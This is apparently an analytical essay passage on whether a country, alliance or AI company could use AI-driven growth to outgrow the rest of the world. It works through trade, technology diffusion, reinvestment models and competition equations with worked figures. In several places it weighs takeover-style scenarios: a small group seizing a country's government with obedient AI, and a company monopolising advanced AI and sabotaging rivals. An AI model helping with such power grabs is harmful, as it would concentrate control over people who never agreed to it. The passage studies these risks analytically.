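### Why the leader needs more than half of world output

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else continued, it would compete with a bloc three times its size. With starting outputs of 3 and 1 in the same equation, the bloc's output becomes infinite after three years and four months, when US output has grown by only half. Trade therefore raises the starting share needed, and a country or bloc has to begin with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

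Davidson accepts this objection but thinks a leader could meet the requirement. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If AI raised US output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would be a little over 70%, and China's would be two-thirds by the same calculation. This is weak evidence, since Britain took four centuries and never came close to half of world output.

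An alliance could start with a majority of world output. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, so losing even Australia, the smallest member, would end the majority.

The leader probably can't raise its share of world output from a quarter to a half by bargaining over trade. If it refused to trade, its share would shrink towards zero, so other countries have little reason to accept a deal that favours it. Davidson notes that the United States hasn't gained a majority share through trade in the past hundred years.

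### The cost of cutting off trade

Davidson is not convinced that dependence on trade would stop a leading country from outgrowing the world. No country can make everything that growth requires. Advanced chips, for instance, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that cut itself off would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and growth might be so fast by then that its output recovered within weeks. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

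The later the break comes, the faster the leader recovers. In the worked example, a leader that lost two-thirds of its output at the start would need almost 17 years to regain it. If the loss came after eight years, recovery would take eight months, and after 8.3 years only 24 days. A leader therefore has good reason to wait, but waiting gives other countries more time to copy its technology.

The assumption that everyone loses the same share of output also matters. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the others lose only half of theirs. The two sides are then equal, so the leader no longer has a majority. A country that specialises in AI software and imports its hardware might well be hit harder than its suppliers.

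### How quickly technology spreads

Davidson finds the third objection the most convincing. A leader has to discover new technologies, but followers can copy them, as Japan and China did during their rapid growth in the twentieth century. AI may be especially easy to copy. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph of performance against inference compute, and he thinks that graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Foreign developers can train their own models on the outputs of any AI they can pay to use, and foreign engineers can take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

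Commercial incentives also favour diffusion. Most of the world's factories, machines and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by selling their services abroad. In Davidson's example, German workers use instructions from American AI to build better robots in existing German factories. If several AI companies compete, the German firms may keep most of the profit. Whoever keeps the profit, the robots are in Germany and can build more robots there.

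A firm that sells technology abroad earns the full price, but the whole country bears the loss of its lead over other countries. Unregulated firms would therefore sell more than a government seeking dominance would want.

A delay in copying does more damage the faster the leader is growing. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, assumes that developing countries adopt AI ten years after the leading economies and that AI eventually adds 16 percentage points to annual growth. After 25 years, incomes in those countries are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. That proportion then stays the same because growth has settled at a constant rate. If growth kept accelerating, the same ten-year delay would produce an ever larger gap.

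If one economy follows the same growth path as another after a delay, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's doubles with each doubling of output that fits into the delay. A six-month delay makes the leader only 1.4 times as large if output doubles every year, but 64 times as large if it doubles every month. To be 100 times as large when output doubles every year, the leader would need to be more than six and a half years ahead.

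Whether delays would shrink as progress sped up is harder to judge. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could pull decisively ahead even if AI progressed gradually. His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdrew a key step in that argument. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows but the time gap stays at three seconds. If a strong wind, representing discoveries that everyone can use, supplies 90% of both cars' acceleration, the time gap shrinks.

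The same happens in the pooled version of Davidson's example, where the leader's output stays 20% higher than the follower's but its lead in time falls from nine months at the start to about a month after four years.

In a 2025 exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo again expected long delays, this time because people take months or years to understand a rival's product and work out how to manufacture it. If AI makes the leader's progress 100 times as fast, whatever followers copy is obsolete by the time they finish. Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, and that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing, since it starts with more clues.

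Each argument depends on a different assumption about the followers' AI. Without good AI, the followers would probably be too slow. If their AI is six months behind the leader's, much depends on how long the fastest software progress lasts. Once the leader's software stops improving quickly, the followers can catch up in AI, and they may still have time to compete if building the new factories takes years.

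To block diffusion, Davidson concludes, a leader with more than half of world output would have to accept lower output in the short term, act as a single coordinated body and try hard to stop its technology from leaving. The United States doesn't currently work like that. Its companies compete for foreign customers, and many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies for the sake of dominance. Davidson sees two ways this could change:

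- The United States and its allies could extend their existing controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China could do something similar.
- A small group could seize power in the leading country, use obedient AI to run the government and economy, and ban any trade that helped others catch up.

He thinks the alliance is the more likely of the two, but says he is more uncertain about diffusion than about any other part of the argument.

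### Reinvestment as a way to keep a lead

A lead can also survive some copying if the leader reinvests enough of its extra income. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two blocs whose advantages in technology and hardware fade over time but also reinforce each other. When hardware is scarce and other investment adjusts quickly, the core of the model is

dx/dt = l·h − c·x

dh/dt = m·(x + h) − b·h

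Here x is the leader's advantage in technology and h its advantage in hardware. Both are logarithms of ratios, and their sum measures the gap in income. The technology advantage fades at rate c as the follower copies, and the hardware advantage fades at rate b as the follower builds its own. The more AI the leader runs, the more it learns about improving it, at a rate l. Finally, m is the strength of the reinvestment loop, in which extra income pays for extra hardware. A small lead grows if

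l·m > c·(b − m)

Suppose the technology advantage fades by 15% a year and the hardware advantage by 20%. With m at 0.1, the top of Sytsma's range, the lead grows if l is above 0.15. With m at 0.03, l has to be above 0.85. With m at 0.003, the bottom of the range, l would have to be almost 10, but the highest value Sytsma considers is 1.

Sytsma's range for m is questionable because it was chosen to match spending on AI infrastructure of between 0.3% and 10% of output, which doesn't measure how fast higher income turns into more hardware. If two blocs spend the same share of income on hardware, the ratio of their hardware stocks moves towards the ratio of their incomes, and it moves faster when hardware wears out quickly. With chips that depreciate by 30% a year, the loop could be considerably stronger than Sytsma assumes.

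The leader and follower converge in about a fifth of Sytsma's 4,000 simulations. In about half, the leader has at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. In 96% of those extreme cases, the technology advantage tends to grow by itself, because better AI helps build better AI.

These proportions depend heavily on the chosen ranges. Sytsma draws the growth rate of the technology advantage evenly from −30% to +50% a year, so the advantage reinforces itself from the outset in more than 60% of simulations. Of the roughly 1,500 simulations in which the technology advantage fades by default, only 82 produce a hundredfold gap. In this model, reinvestment can make a lead permanent but rarely produces extreme dominance within 20 years unless AI is also improving itself.

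A lead is also harder for a follower to stop when it involves self-improving AI. Sytsma tests measures that the follower takes once the leader has five times its income. The strongest package, which slows both the leader's research and its hardware expansion, prevents a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-improving AI but only 12% of cases with it.

### A bloc that could split again

If 51 of 100 equal countries can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Countries that foresee this may prefer a rule that nobody is ever left behind. Davidson takes this objection seriously but offers several answers. The 51 countries might accept the risk, or use AI to make binding promises to each other. He finds two other answers more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy could unite the bloc of 51 without giving any part of it a reason to break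 away. Alternatively, if the bloc is a single country, its government can prevent a split.

The second answer doesn't help the alliance that has a majority today, because it has no common government. The United States would produce almost exactly half of the alliance's output, so its partners would have good reason to worry about being outgrown next. They might insist on keeping control of ASML's machines and other essential technology, which would make the alliance harder to break up but also harder to run as one.

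### What an economic lead would be worth

Explosive growth has to end eventually, and followers could then catch up. Davidson's second argument is that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that produced 90% of world output could make its lead permanent by claiming 90% of the energy and materials in the solar system. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of output could claim much more than 60% of those resources. Other countries would try to stop the leader, but the first to arrive might have a large advantage.

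Even a permanent economic lead might not bring control over other countries. Davidson's essay deliberately sets military force aside, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected to this. The US economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't dictate to Russia, because Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In an interview with Rodriguez, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani add that no country can test a disarming first strike on the real target, so its leaders could hardly be confident that the strike would work.

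Davidson replied that a large enough economic lead would eventually bring technology that could prevent retaliation. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that an economy twice the size of its rival's might have a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. That comparison seems too simple because, although output has taken roughly 30 years to double in the past, one country's economy can be twice as large as another's merely because it has more people.

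### One company against $400 trillion

Davidson argues that a company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI to outgrow the world. It might get one by being the first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's AI chips, which it could afford because its better algorithms would let it earn more from each chip. It could also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. The company would then control nearly all the world's cognitive labour, but it would still need factories, robots and power plants.

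Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual output. No company could buy half of that, so a company would have to build capital that could quickly reproduce itself. He supposes the company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up in AI.

| Time for the company's capital to double | Capital after nine months |
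|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion |
| 3 months | $8 trillion |
| 2 months | $23 trillion |
| 1 month | $512 trillion |

The company overtakes everyone else if it doubles every month, but ends up with about 5% of the world's capital if it doubles every two months. The calculation assumes that the rest of the world builds nothing in the meantime.

Most published estimates are close to the first row. *The industrial explosion*, by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates that fully automated factories using current physical technology could reproduce themselves about once a year. Damon Binder reaches a similar figure in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*. *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the method, which uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how quickly the economy's physical capital could reproduce itself if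 labour were free.

The world's capital now produces about 25 cents of output per dollar each year. Under the one-owner equation, capital would need to produce about 69 cents per dollar to double yearly, nearly three times the current figure, even with no depreciation and all output reinvested. To double monthly under the same assumptions, it would need to produce more than $8 per dollar each year, or 33 times the current figure.

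### Davidson's revision and Kokotajlo's reply

Davidson originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely soon after AGI arrived. He later added a note to the essay saying that he should have started from the AI a company would have after a software explosion ended. Such AI might design much better robots and learn more from each one it built, so he now finds the company scenario more plausible.

In the discussion that followed, Davidson described what might be the most plausible version. The company has a six-month lead and $250 billion of physical capital, which doubles monthly at first and then faster. The result depends almost entirely on how quickly the pace rises. If it stays at one doubling a month, the company ends with $16 trillion, or 4% of what everyone else owns, but if the pace doubles after every three doublings, the company passes everyone else's $400 trillion in about four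 months. The estimates of yearly doubling are based on existing production methods, so they give little indication of how quickly the pace could rise. Davidson said he would still bet against the company.

Kokotajlo thinks the company could outgrow the world by trading with it. The company would sell products such as medicines, software, films and consulting, and spend the income on raw materials and labour. It would use these to build robots and factories that could reproduce themselves, and it would keep the best designs for its own use. Once it had enough robots and factories, it would no longer need the money. This is a reinvestment loop like that of OpenAI or Anthropic, except that the company would spend its income on an entire industrial base instead of only computing power.

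The plan partly avoids the problem of technology diffusion that a leading country faces. Each of the country's firms wants to sell whatever earns the most, including the technology behind the country's lead, whereas a single company can choose to sell medicines and keep its robots.

Funding is an obstacle, though perhaps not for long. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would need almost 15 years of sales to buy the first $1 trillion of capital. A company that controlled nearly all cognitive labour would presumably earn far more and could raise money from investors. But governments could tax what it produced on their territory, and would have strong security reasons to intervene before its factories could supply an army.

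Suppliers could demand a large share of the gains too. Davidson points out that ASML could refuse a poor offer, wait six months and deal with the next AI developer. Kokotajlo answers that the AI company could buy ASML, hire away its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson doubts that going to the suppliers would save much time, since ASML built up its equipment from many years of their output. Who is right depends largely on how long the AI company's monopoly lasts. ASML would have little choice but to accept the company's terms if no other developer could catch up for years, but it could wait if a rival were only a few months behind.

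## Competing AI firms that reinvest at different rates

A company could outgrow the world only if its rivals in AI fell behind first. Whether they would depends partly on the share of income each firm spends on compute and partly on how strongly income responds to compute. Depending on that response, the firm that reinvests more may end up with a fixed advantage, a steadily growing one, or the whole market. The two-firm equations here are only an illustration, built from the one-owner equation with invented numbers.

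### Two firms that don't share customers

Suppose at first that the firms sell to different customers, so that each follows the one-owner equation by itself:

dK₁/dt = s₁·a·K₁^θ − δ·K₁

dK₂/dt = s₂·a·K₂^θ − δ·K₂

As in the opening example, $10 billion of chips earn $8 billion a year, and 30% of the chips drop out of use each year.

Suppose θ is 0.5 and both firms start with $10 billion of chips, but firm 1 reinvests 75% of its income and firm 2 reinvests 37.5%. Firm 2 can only replace the chips that wear out, so its stock stays at $10 billion. Firm 1's stock grows to $40 billion, where its reinvestment also only covers wear. Each stock settles at (s·a/δ)^(1/(1−θ)), and the outer exponent is 2 when θ is 0.5. Firm 1 therefore ends up with four times as much compute by reinvesting at twice the rate, and the gap then stops growing.

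With θ at 1, a firm that reinvests 75% grows at 30% a year and one that reinvests 60% grows at 18% (both continuous rates). The ratio of their chip stocks is e^(0.12·t), which reaches 1.8 after five years and keeps growing without limit, but the faster firm takes 38 years to own 99% of their combined chips.

When θ is above 1, a lead grows even if both firms reinvest the same share. In the last column of the table, firm 1 starts with a 20% lead, θ is 1.2, and both firms reinvest 75%.

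| Years | θ = 0.5, 75% against 37.5% | θ = 1, 75% against 60% | θ = 1.2, both 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 11 | – |

The last column has no entry for year 20 because both stocks have become infinite by then. As in Davidson's two-country equation, the lead in time never changes, and here it is only seven months.

When θ is only slightly above 1, a smaller firm can overcome a large size disadvantage by reinvesting moderately more of its income. With θ at 1.2, a firm half as large as its rival grows just as fast if it reinvests 86% of its income and the rival reinvests 75%. A firm a tenth as large would need to reinvest 119%, which is possible only with investors' money.

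These gaps in compute also produce fairly small gaps in capability. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so having 1.8 times as much adds about 4 points. If models gain 17 points a year, as the growth rates in the model of recursive self-improvement imply, a firm that reinvests 75% for five years would be about three months ahead of one that reinvests 60%.

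### One market of fixed size

Now suppose that both firms sell to the same customers, who spend M a year in total, and that a firm's share of the market varies as its compute to the power γ. Firm 1 then earns

R₁ = M·K₁^γ / (K₁^γ + K₂^γ)

and firm 2 earns the rest. At γ = 0 they split the market equally however many chips they own, and at γ = 1 they split it in proportion to their chips. The ratio K₁/K₂ grows at the rate

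M/(K₁^γ + K₂^γ) · (s₁·K₁^(γ−1) − s₂·K₂^(γ−1))

If both firms reinvest the same share and firm 1 is larger, the second bracket is positive when γ exceeds 1, and firm 1 pulls further ahead. The bracket is zero when γ is 1, and when γ is below 1 it is negative and the firms converge. The market size M appears only outside that bracket, so it affects how fast the gap changes but not whether it widens or narrows.

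The table shows this for firms with $20 billion and $10 billion of chips in a market worth $24 billion a year. Both reinvest 75%.

| γ | Larger firm's market share | Larger firm's growth | Smaller firm's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 23% | 45% |
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 36% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 85% | 46% | −3% |

The firms' combined stock levels off at $60 billion for any value of γ, because the market can't pay for more. One firm can therefore take over the market while total compute doesn't grow. Once the total has levelled off, a small percentage gap between the firms halves about every four and a half years at γ = 0.5. The gap doubles in about the same time at γ = 1.5, and about every year and a half at γ = 2.5.

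If the firms reinvest different shares, s₁ and s₂, and γ is below 1, the ratio of their chips settles at (s₁/s₂)^(1/(1−γ)). This ratio is again fourfold when γ is 0.5 and one firm reinvests twice the share that the other does. At γ = 1, the firm that reinvests the larger share ends up with nearly all the chips. Above 1, the outcome also depends on the firms' starting sizes. A smaller firm that reinvests twice its rival's share overtakes the rival if it starts with more than a quarter of the rival's chips at γ = 1.5, or more than half at γ = 2.

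Biologists have studied similar equations for the molecules that copied themselves before life began. *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators* covers the equivalent of γ = 2, in which each type makes enzymes that help it reproduce. Once one type has taken over, a more efficient newcomer can't displace it unless it starts above a threshold. When molecules multiply more slowly than exponentially, the result is what *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* calls a "coexistence of everyone".

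The threshold at γ = 1 persists when growth is random. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) studies a process in which a bin's probability of receiving the next ball depends on how many balls it already holds. If the probability is proportional to that number raised to a power above 1, one bin eventually receives every new ball. A bin that holds more than half of a large number of balls will very probably keep its lead. *A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (2023) observes that monopolies in real markets are usually weaker than this model predicts, and that more than one very large competitor often survives.

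### Why θ and γ can differ

In a shared market, a firm's θ equals γ times its rivals' combined market share. With γ at 1.5, a firm with half the market has a θ of 0.75, and one with 90% has a θ of 0.15. The leader can thus pull away even though doubling its compute wouldn't double its revenue. If both firms double their compute, neither earns more.

*Power Couple?* (2026) models two AI developers that choose their capabilities and then their prices. In this model, competition can reduce the elasticity of revenue to capability, so revenue grows more slowly as both developers scale up.

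Saturation has a similar effect on a firm that has already won most of the customers. Such a firm gains little from more chips and would probably cut its reinvestment rate, which the equations hold constant. A rival could then catch up somewhat. A new use for AI would enlarge the market and speed up any existing growth or decline in the gap, unless it also changed γ by attracting customers with different needs.

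### No model of the whole loop

No published model appears both to follow rival AI firms that buy compute with their own profits and to estimate θ or γ from data. Zhang and Zhang (2026) come closest in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*. In their framework, at equal prices, an AI model's market share is proportional to its capability raised to the power 2.5. They chose this value to reflect "a high but not infinite willingness to substitute" one AI model for another, so it is more an assumption than a measurement.

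The 2.5 also refers to capability, whereas γ refers to compute. In Zhang and Zhang's production function, 1% more compute with the same data raises capability by roughly 0.46%, which makes γ about 1.1. If a firm's data grows in proportion to its compute, γ is above 3. Under their parameters, the market is therefore either just over the threshold for divergence or far beyond it, depending on whether data grows with compute.

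In a simulation of four equal firms, one raises its investment relative to revenue by 50% in the fifth year. Within another five years it has nearly the whole market. Its rivals' models keep improving, but customers compare models with one another, so the rivals' sales fall and they can afford less investment. To hold their market share, they would have to spend about 1.7 times as much on research.

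The reported speed of this collapse isn't reliable. Zhang and Zhang report that, before the change, the value of a firm's model falls by 23% a year, but their formula and parameters give about 36%. Their mathematical condition for a winner-takes-all market describes a loop in which a popular model collects more user data and improves as a result, and it leaves out profits spent on compute.

Other models leave out more of the reinvestment loop. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes a monopolist and leaves competition to future work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs, but their compute doubles every six months regardless of what they earn. As a result, the share of compute a lab devotes to research has surprisingly little effect on its speed. Cutting this share from 50% to 25% delays a lab's arrival at the final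 level of capability by only four months, from 18 to 22, because the lab has more chips by the later stages.

Evidence on γ is no better. The rough estimates of θ from company figures don't show how customers chose between firms, because the whole market was growing and rivals were also buying chips.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic gives contradictory estimates of γ. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent less on compute than OpenAI and earned more, which would make γ negative. Over the preceding year, however, Anthropic's revenue grew about four times as much as OpenAI's, while its compute spending grew 1.6 times as much, which would make γ about 3. Differences in products, prices and accounting clearly affect these figures too much for two firms' totals to determine γ.

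### What a small budget can buy

γ depends partly on how much better a model becomes when its developer spends more. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year, with one that always spends $1,000. Both start with the same budget, and both benefit as hardware and algorithms improve, which multiplies the compute they get for each dollar by about 3.9 a year.

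Gundlach and colleagues measure performance by loss, the error a model makes in predicting text. They use a standard scaling law in which loss falls towards a floor of 1.7 as effective compute C grows:

loss = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The gap between the two developers peaks at about 0.2 after a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years, the frontier developer spends about 340,000 times as much as the other, but the gap has fallen to about 0.09 because both models are approaching the same floor and the frontier model has less and less room to improve.

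The gap closes sooner for people who only want to run a model, because the price of using a model of a given quality has fallen at least ninefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best available. When they compared models by size instead of price, the data were inconclusive, though the gap seemed to be constant or widening.

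Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that whether the gap between two developers closes depends on how it is measured. They call a measure "meek" if the gap eventually vanishes even though one developer's effective compute (C) keeps growing at a faster exponential rate, and "mighty" otherwise. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. Given a mild condition on its shape, a measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), and almost no useful measure grows that slowly.

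Two measures of the same AI systems illustrate the difference. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Task success is the probability that it completes a task of fixed length. Fogelson and colleagues assume that the frontier time horizon doubles every seven months. They also assume that a developer whose budget stays at GPT-4's level follows the same path at 55% of the speed, starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023. Their assumptions give these results:

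| Year | Time horizon, frontier | Time horizon, fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks, frontier | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 2030 | 400 hours | 9.5 hours | 99.4% | 87% |
| 2033 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

The gap in time horizon grows without limit, but the gap in success on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and nearly disappears by 2033. Fogelson and colleagues present these as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

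They also prove that slower growth in compute wouldn't change which measures converge. If the developers' effective compute grows as different powers of time, tᵃ and tᵇ, instead of exponentially, each measure keeps its classification as meek or mighty. The proof replaces time with its logarithm, so the same events happen in the same order but much more slowly.

With matching exponents, a gap that exponential growth would produce after three years takes 20 years to appear, and one that it would produce after ten years takes about 22,000. "Eventually" may therefore be too late to matter to any firm. The theorem also doesn't cover two firms whose compute levels off, which happens when θ is 0.5. The ratio of their compute stays at four, so the leader's advantage stops growing even on a measure that rises with the logarithm of compute.

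In the two-firm equations, a developer with a fixed budget would be a firm that only replaces its worn-out chips. Competing AI firms aren't much like that, and those that also reinvest stay closer to the leader. The result on measures still matters for them because it affects how much a given lead in compute is worth to customers.

### When a better model earns more

A customer who needs one-hour tasks done reliably has less reason each year to pay extra for the frontier model. If most customers are like that customer, γ falls as models improve, and a firm can't use a lead in compute to finance a larger one. A customer who wants AI to take on the longest possible projects will keep paying extra for the frontier model.

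The same task can fall into either category. Fogelson and colleagues note that accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the number of nines in it, as in 99.9% or 99.99%, can grow without limit. Under the usual scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. A bank whose losses are proportional to the number of errors would value each halving less than the one before, and would eventually stop paying for more. A customer that runs a million steps in a row, where a single error ruins the result, might pay for several more halvings.

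A small lead in model quality can stay valuable when customers compete with each other. Any smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger chess program gives an advantage only against other programs. Trading firms and companies defending against cyberattacks may likewise have to beat opponents that use AI, and a government contract that goes to whichever model scores highest rewards even a tiny advantage. In such markets γ could be far above 1 even when the models are almost equally good.

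Convergence in capability is therefore weak evidence of convergence in revenue. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that the frontier has become more crowded and usage has spread across more developers. The spread in usage is consistent with a low γ, but it could also come from copying, price cuts or investors funding rivals' growth. Usage is also an imperfect guide to revenue, since a few demanding customers may provide much of the industry's income.

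Fogelson and colleagues regard revenue as an especially important measure because the gap in compute may shrink if revenue from larger models stops growing fast enough to pay for them. Whether a measure is meek or mighty when two budgets grow exponentially would then matter less, since the leader could no longer afford exponential growth.

### Copying and faster research

Copying reduces the leader's advantage in algorithms but not its advantage in chips. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimate how much algorithms and compute each contribute to performance, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For the best models, 80 to 90% of performance came from training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold at the frontier. Algorithmic progress shared by the whole field contributed a factor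 of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024.

Methods mattered much more for smaller models, where some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same performance. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a low fixed score fell by a factor of 50. A follower with good methods can therefore offer a cheap model of last year's quality, but Mertens and colleagues conclude that it is likely to fall behind at the frontier without more compute.

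Their estimates don't neatly separate invention from copying. They count the use of "teacher models", where a firm trains a small model on a larger one's output, as part of a developer's private advantage, or "secret sauce". If the larger model belongs to a rival, some of that advantage comes from copying. The main results also rest on a single benchmark and end before the rapid progress of 2026.

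In the shared market, even a short delay in copying can produce a large gap in chips. Suppose that both firms reinvest the same share, and that market share depends on effective compute, not just on chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and firm 2 is always six months behind, firm 1 gets 1.7 times as much from each chip. The ratio of their chips then settles at

1.7^(γ/(1−γ))

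Firm 1 ends up with 1.7 times as many chips when γ is 0.5, and nine times as many when γ is 0.8. When γ is 1 or above, the ratio never settles. Convergence under equal reinvestment thus requires both fast copying and a low γ. In Gan's model, no lab can get ahead if all labs publish their findings immediately, but Gan notes that real labs publish with a delay and keep some research private.

The same delay gives the leader a larger advantage when research is faster. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, a six-month delay would let firm 1 get more than three times as much from each chip as its follower, and with γ at 0.5 it would end up with more than three times as many chips. If the leader's AI sped up its own research but didn't help followers copy it, the leader's advantage would keep growing and the ratio of their chips would never settle, even with γ at 0.5.

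Fogelson and colleagues say that some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. Slower copying alone would delay followers on a fixed budget, but they would still catch up with the leader on measures with an upper limit, as long as some progress reached everyone.

### Investors who back the follower

Outside capital can hold a gap steady even when the leader reinvests more. In the example with θ at 1, the firm growing at 18% a year can match the leader's 30% if investors give it 12% of the value of its chips each year. If it starts with $10 billion of chips, it would need about $14 billion from investors over five years. Without that money, the leader would be 1.8 times its size by the end of the period.

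In the shared market, investors may even have a reason to prefer the smaller firm. An extra dollar of chips raises firm 1's revenue by

γ·M·(share of firm 1)·(share of firm 2) / K₁

For firm 2 the formula is the same except that K₂ replaces K₁. If firm 1 has twice as many chips, the extra dollar earns twice as much at firm 2, for every positive γ. The leader pulls away when γ exceeds 1 because it has more income to reinvest, even though the follower would get more from each new chip. Investors who could move money freely to wherever an extra chip earned most would therefore tend to close the gap.

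This assumes that the firms have equally good methods and that investors care only about the next dollar of revenue. In a fixed market, all of that revenue comes from the rival, so an investor with equal stakes in both firms gains nothing. If investors expect one firm to win the whole market, they may back the leader, which would have the same effect as a higher γ.

Cunningham and colleagues would like to see, among other data, credible estimates of how a firm's cost of raising money changes when its models improve. If a small lead in capability makes capital much cheaper, investors widen the gaps between firms. If followers can raise money on nearly the same terms as the leader, differences in how much profit firms reinvest will matter little while the funding lasts.
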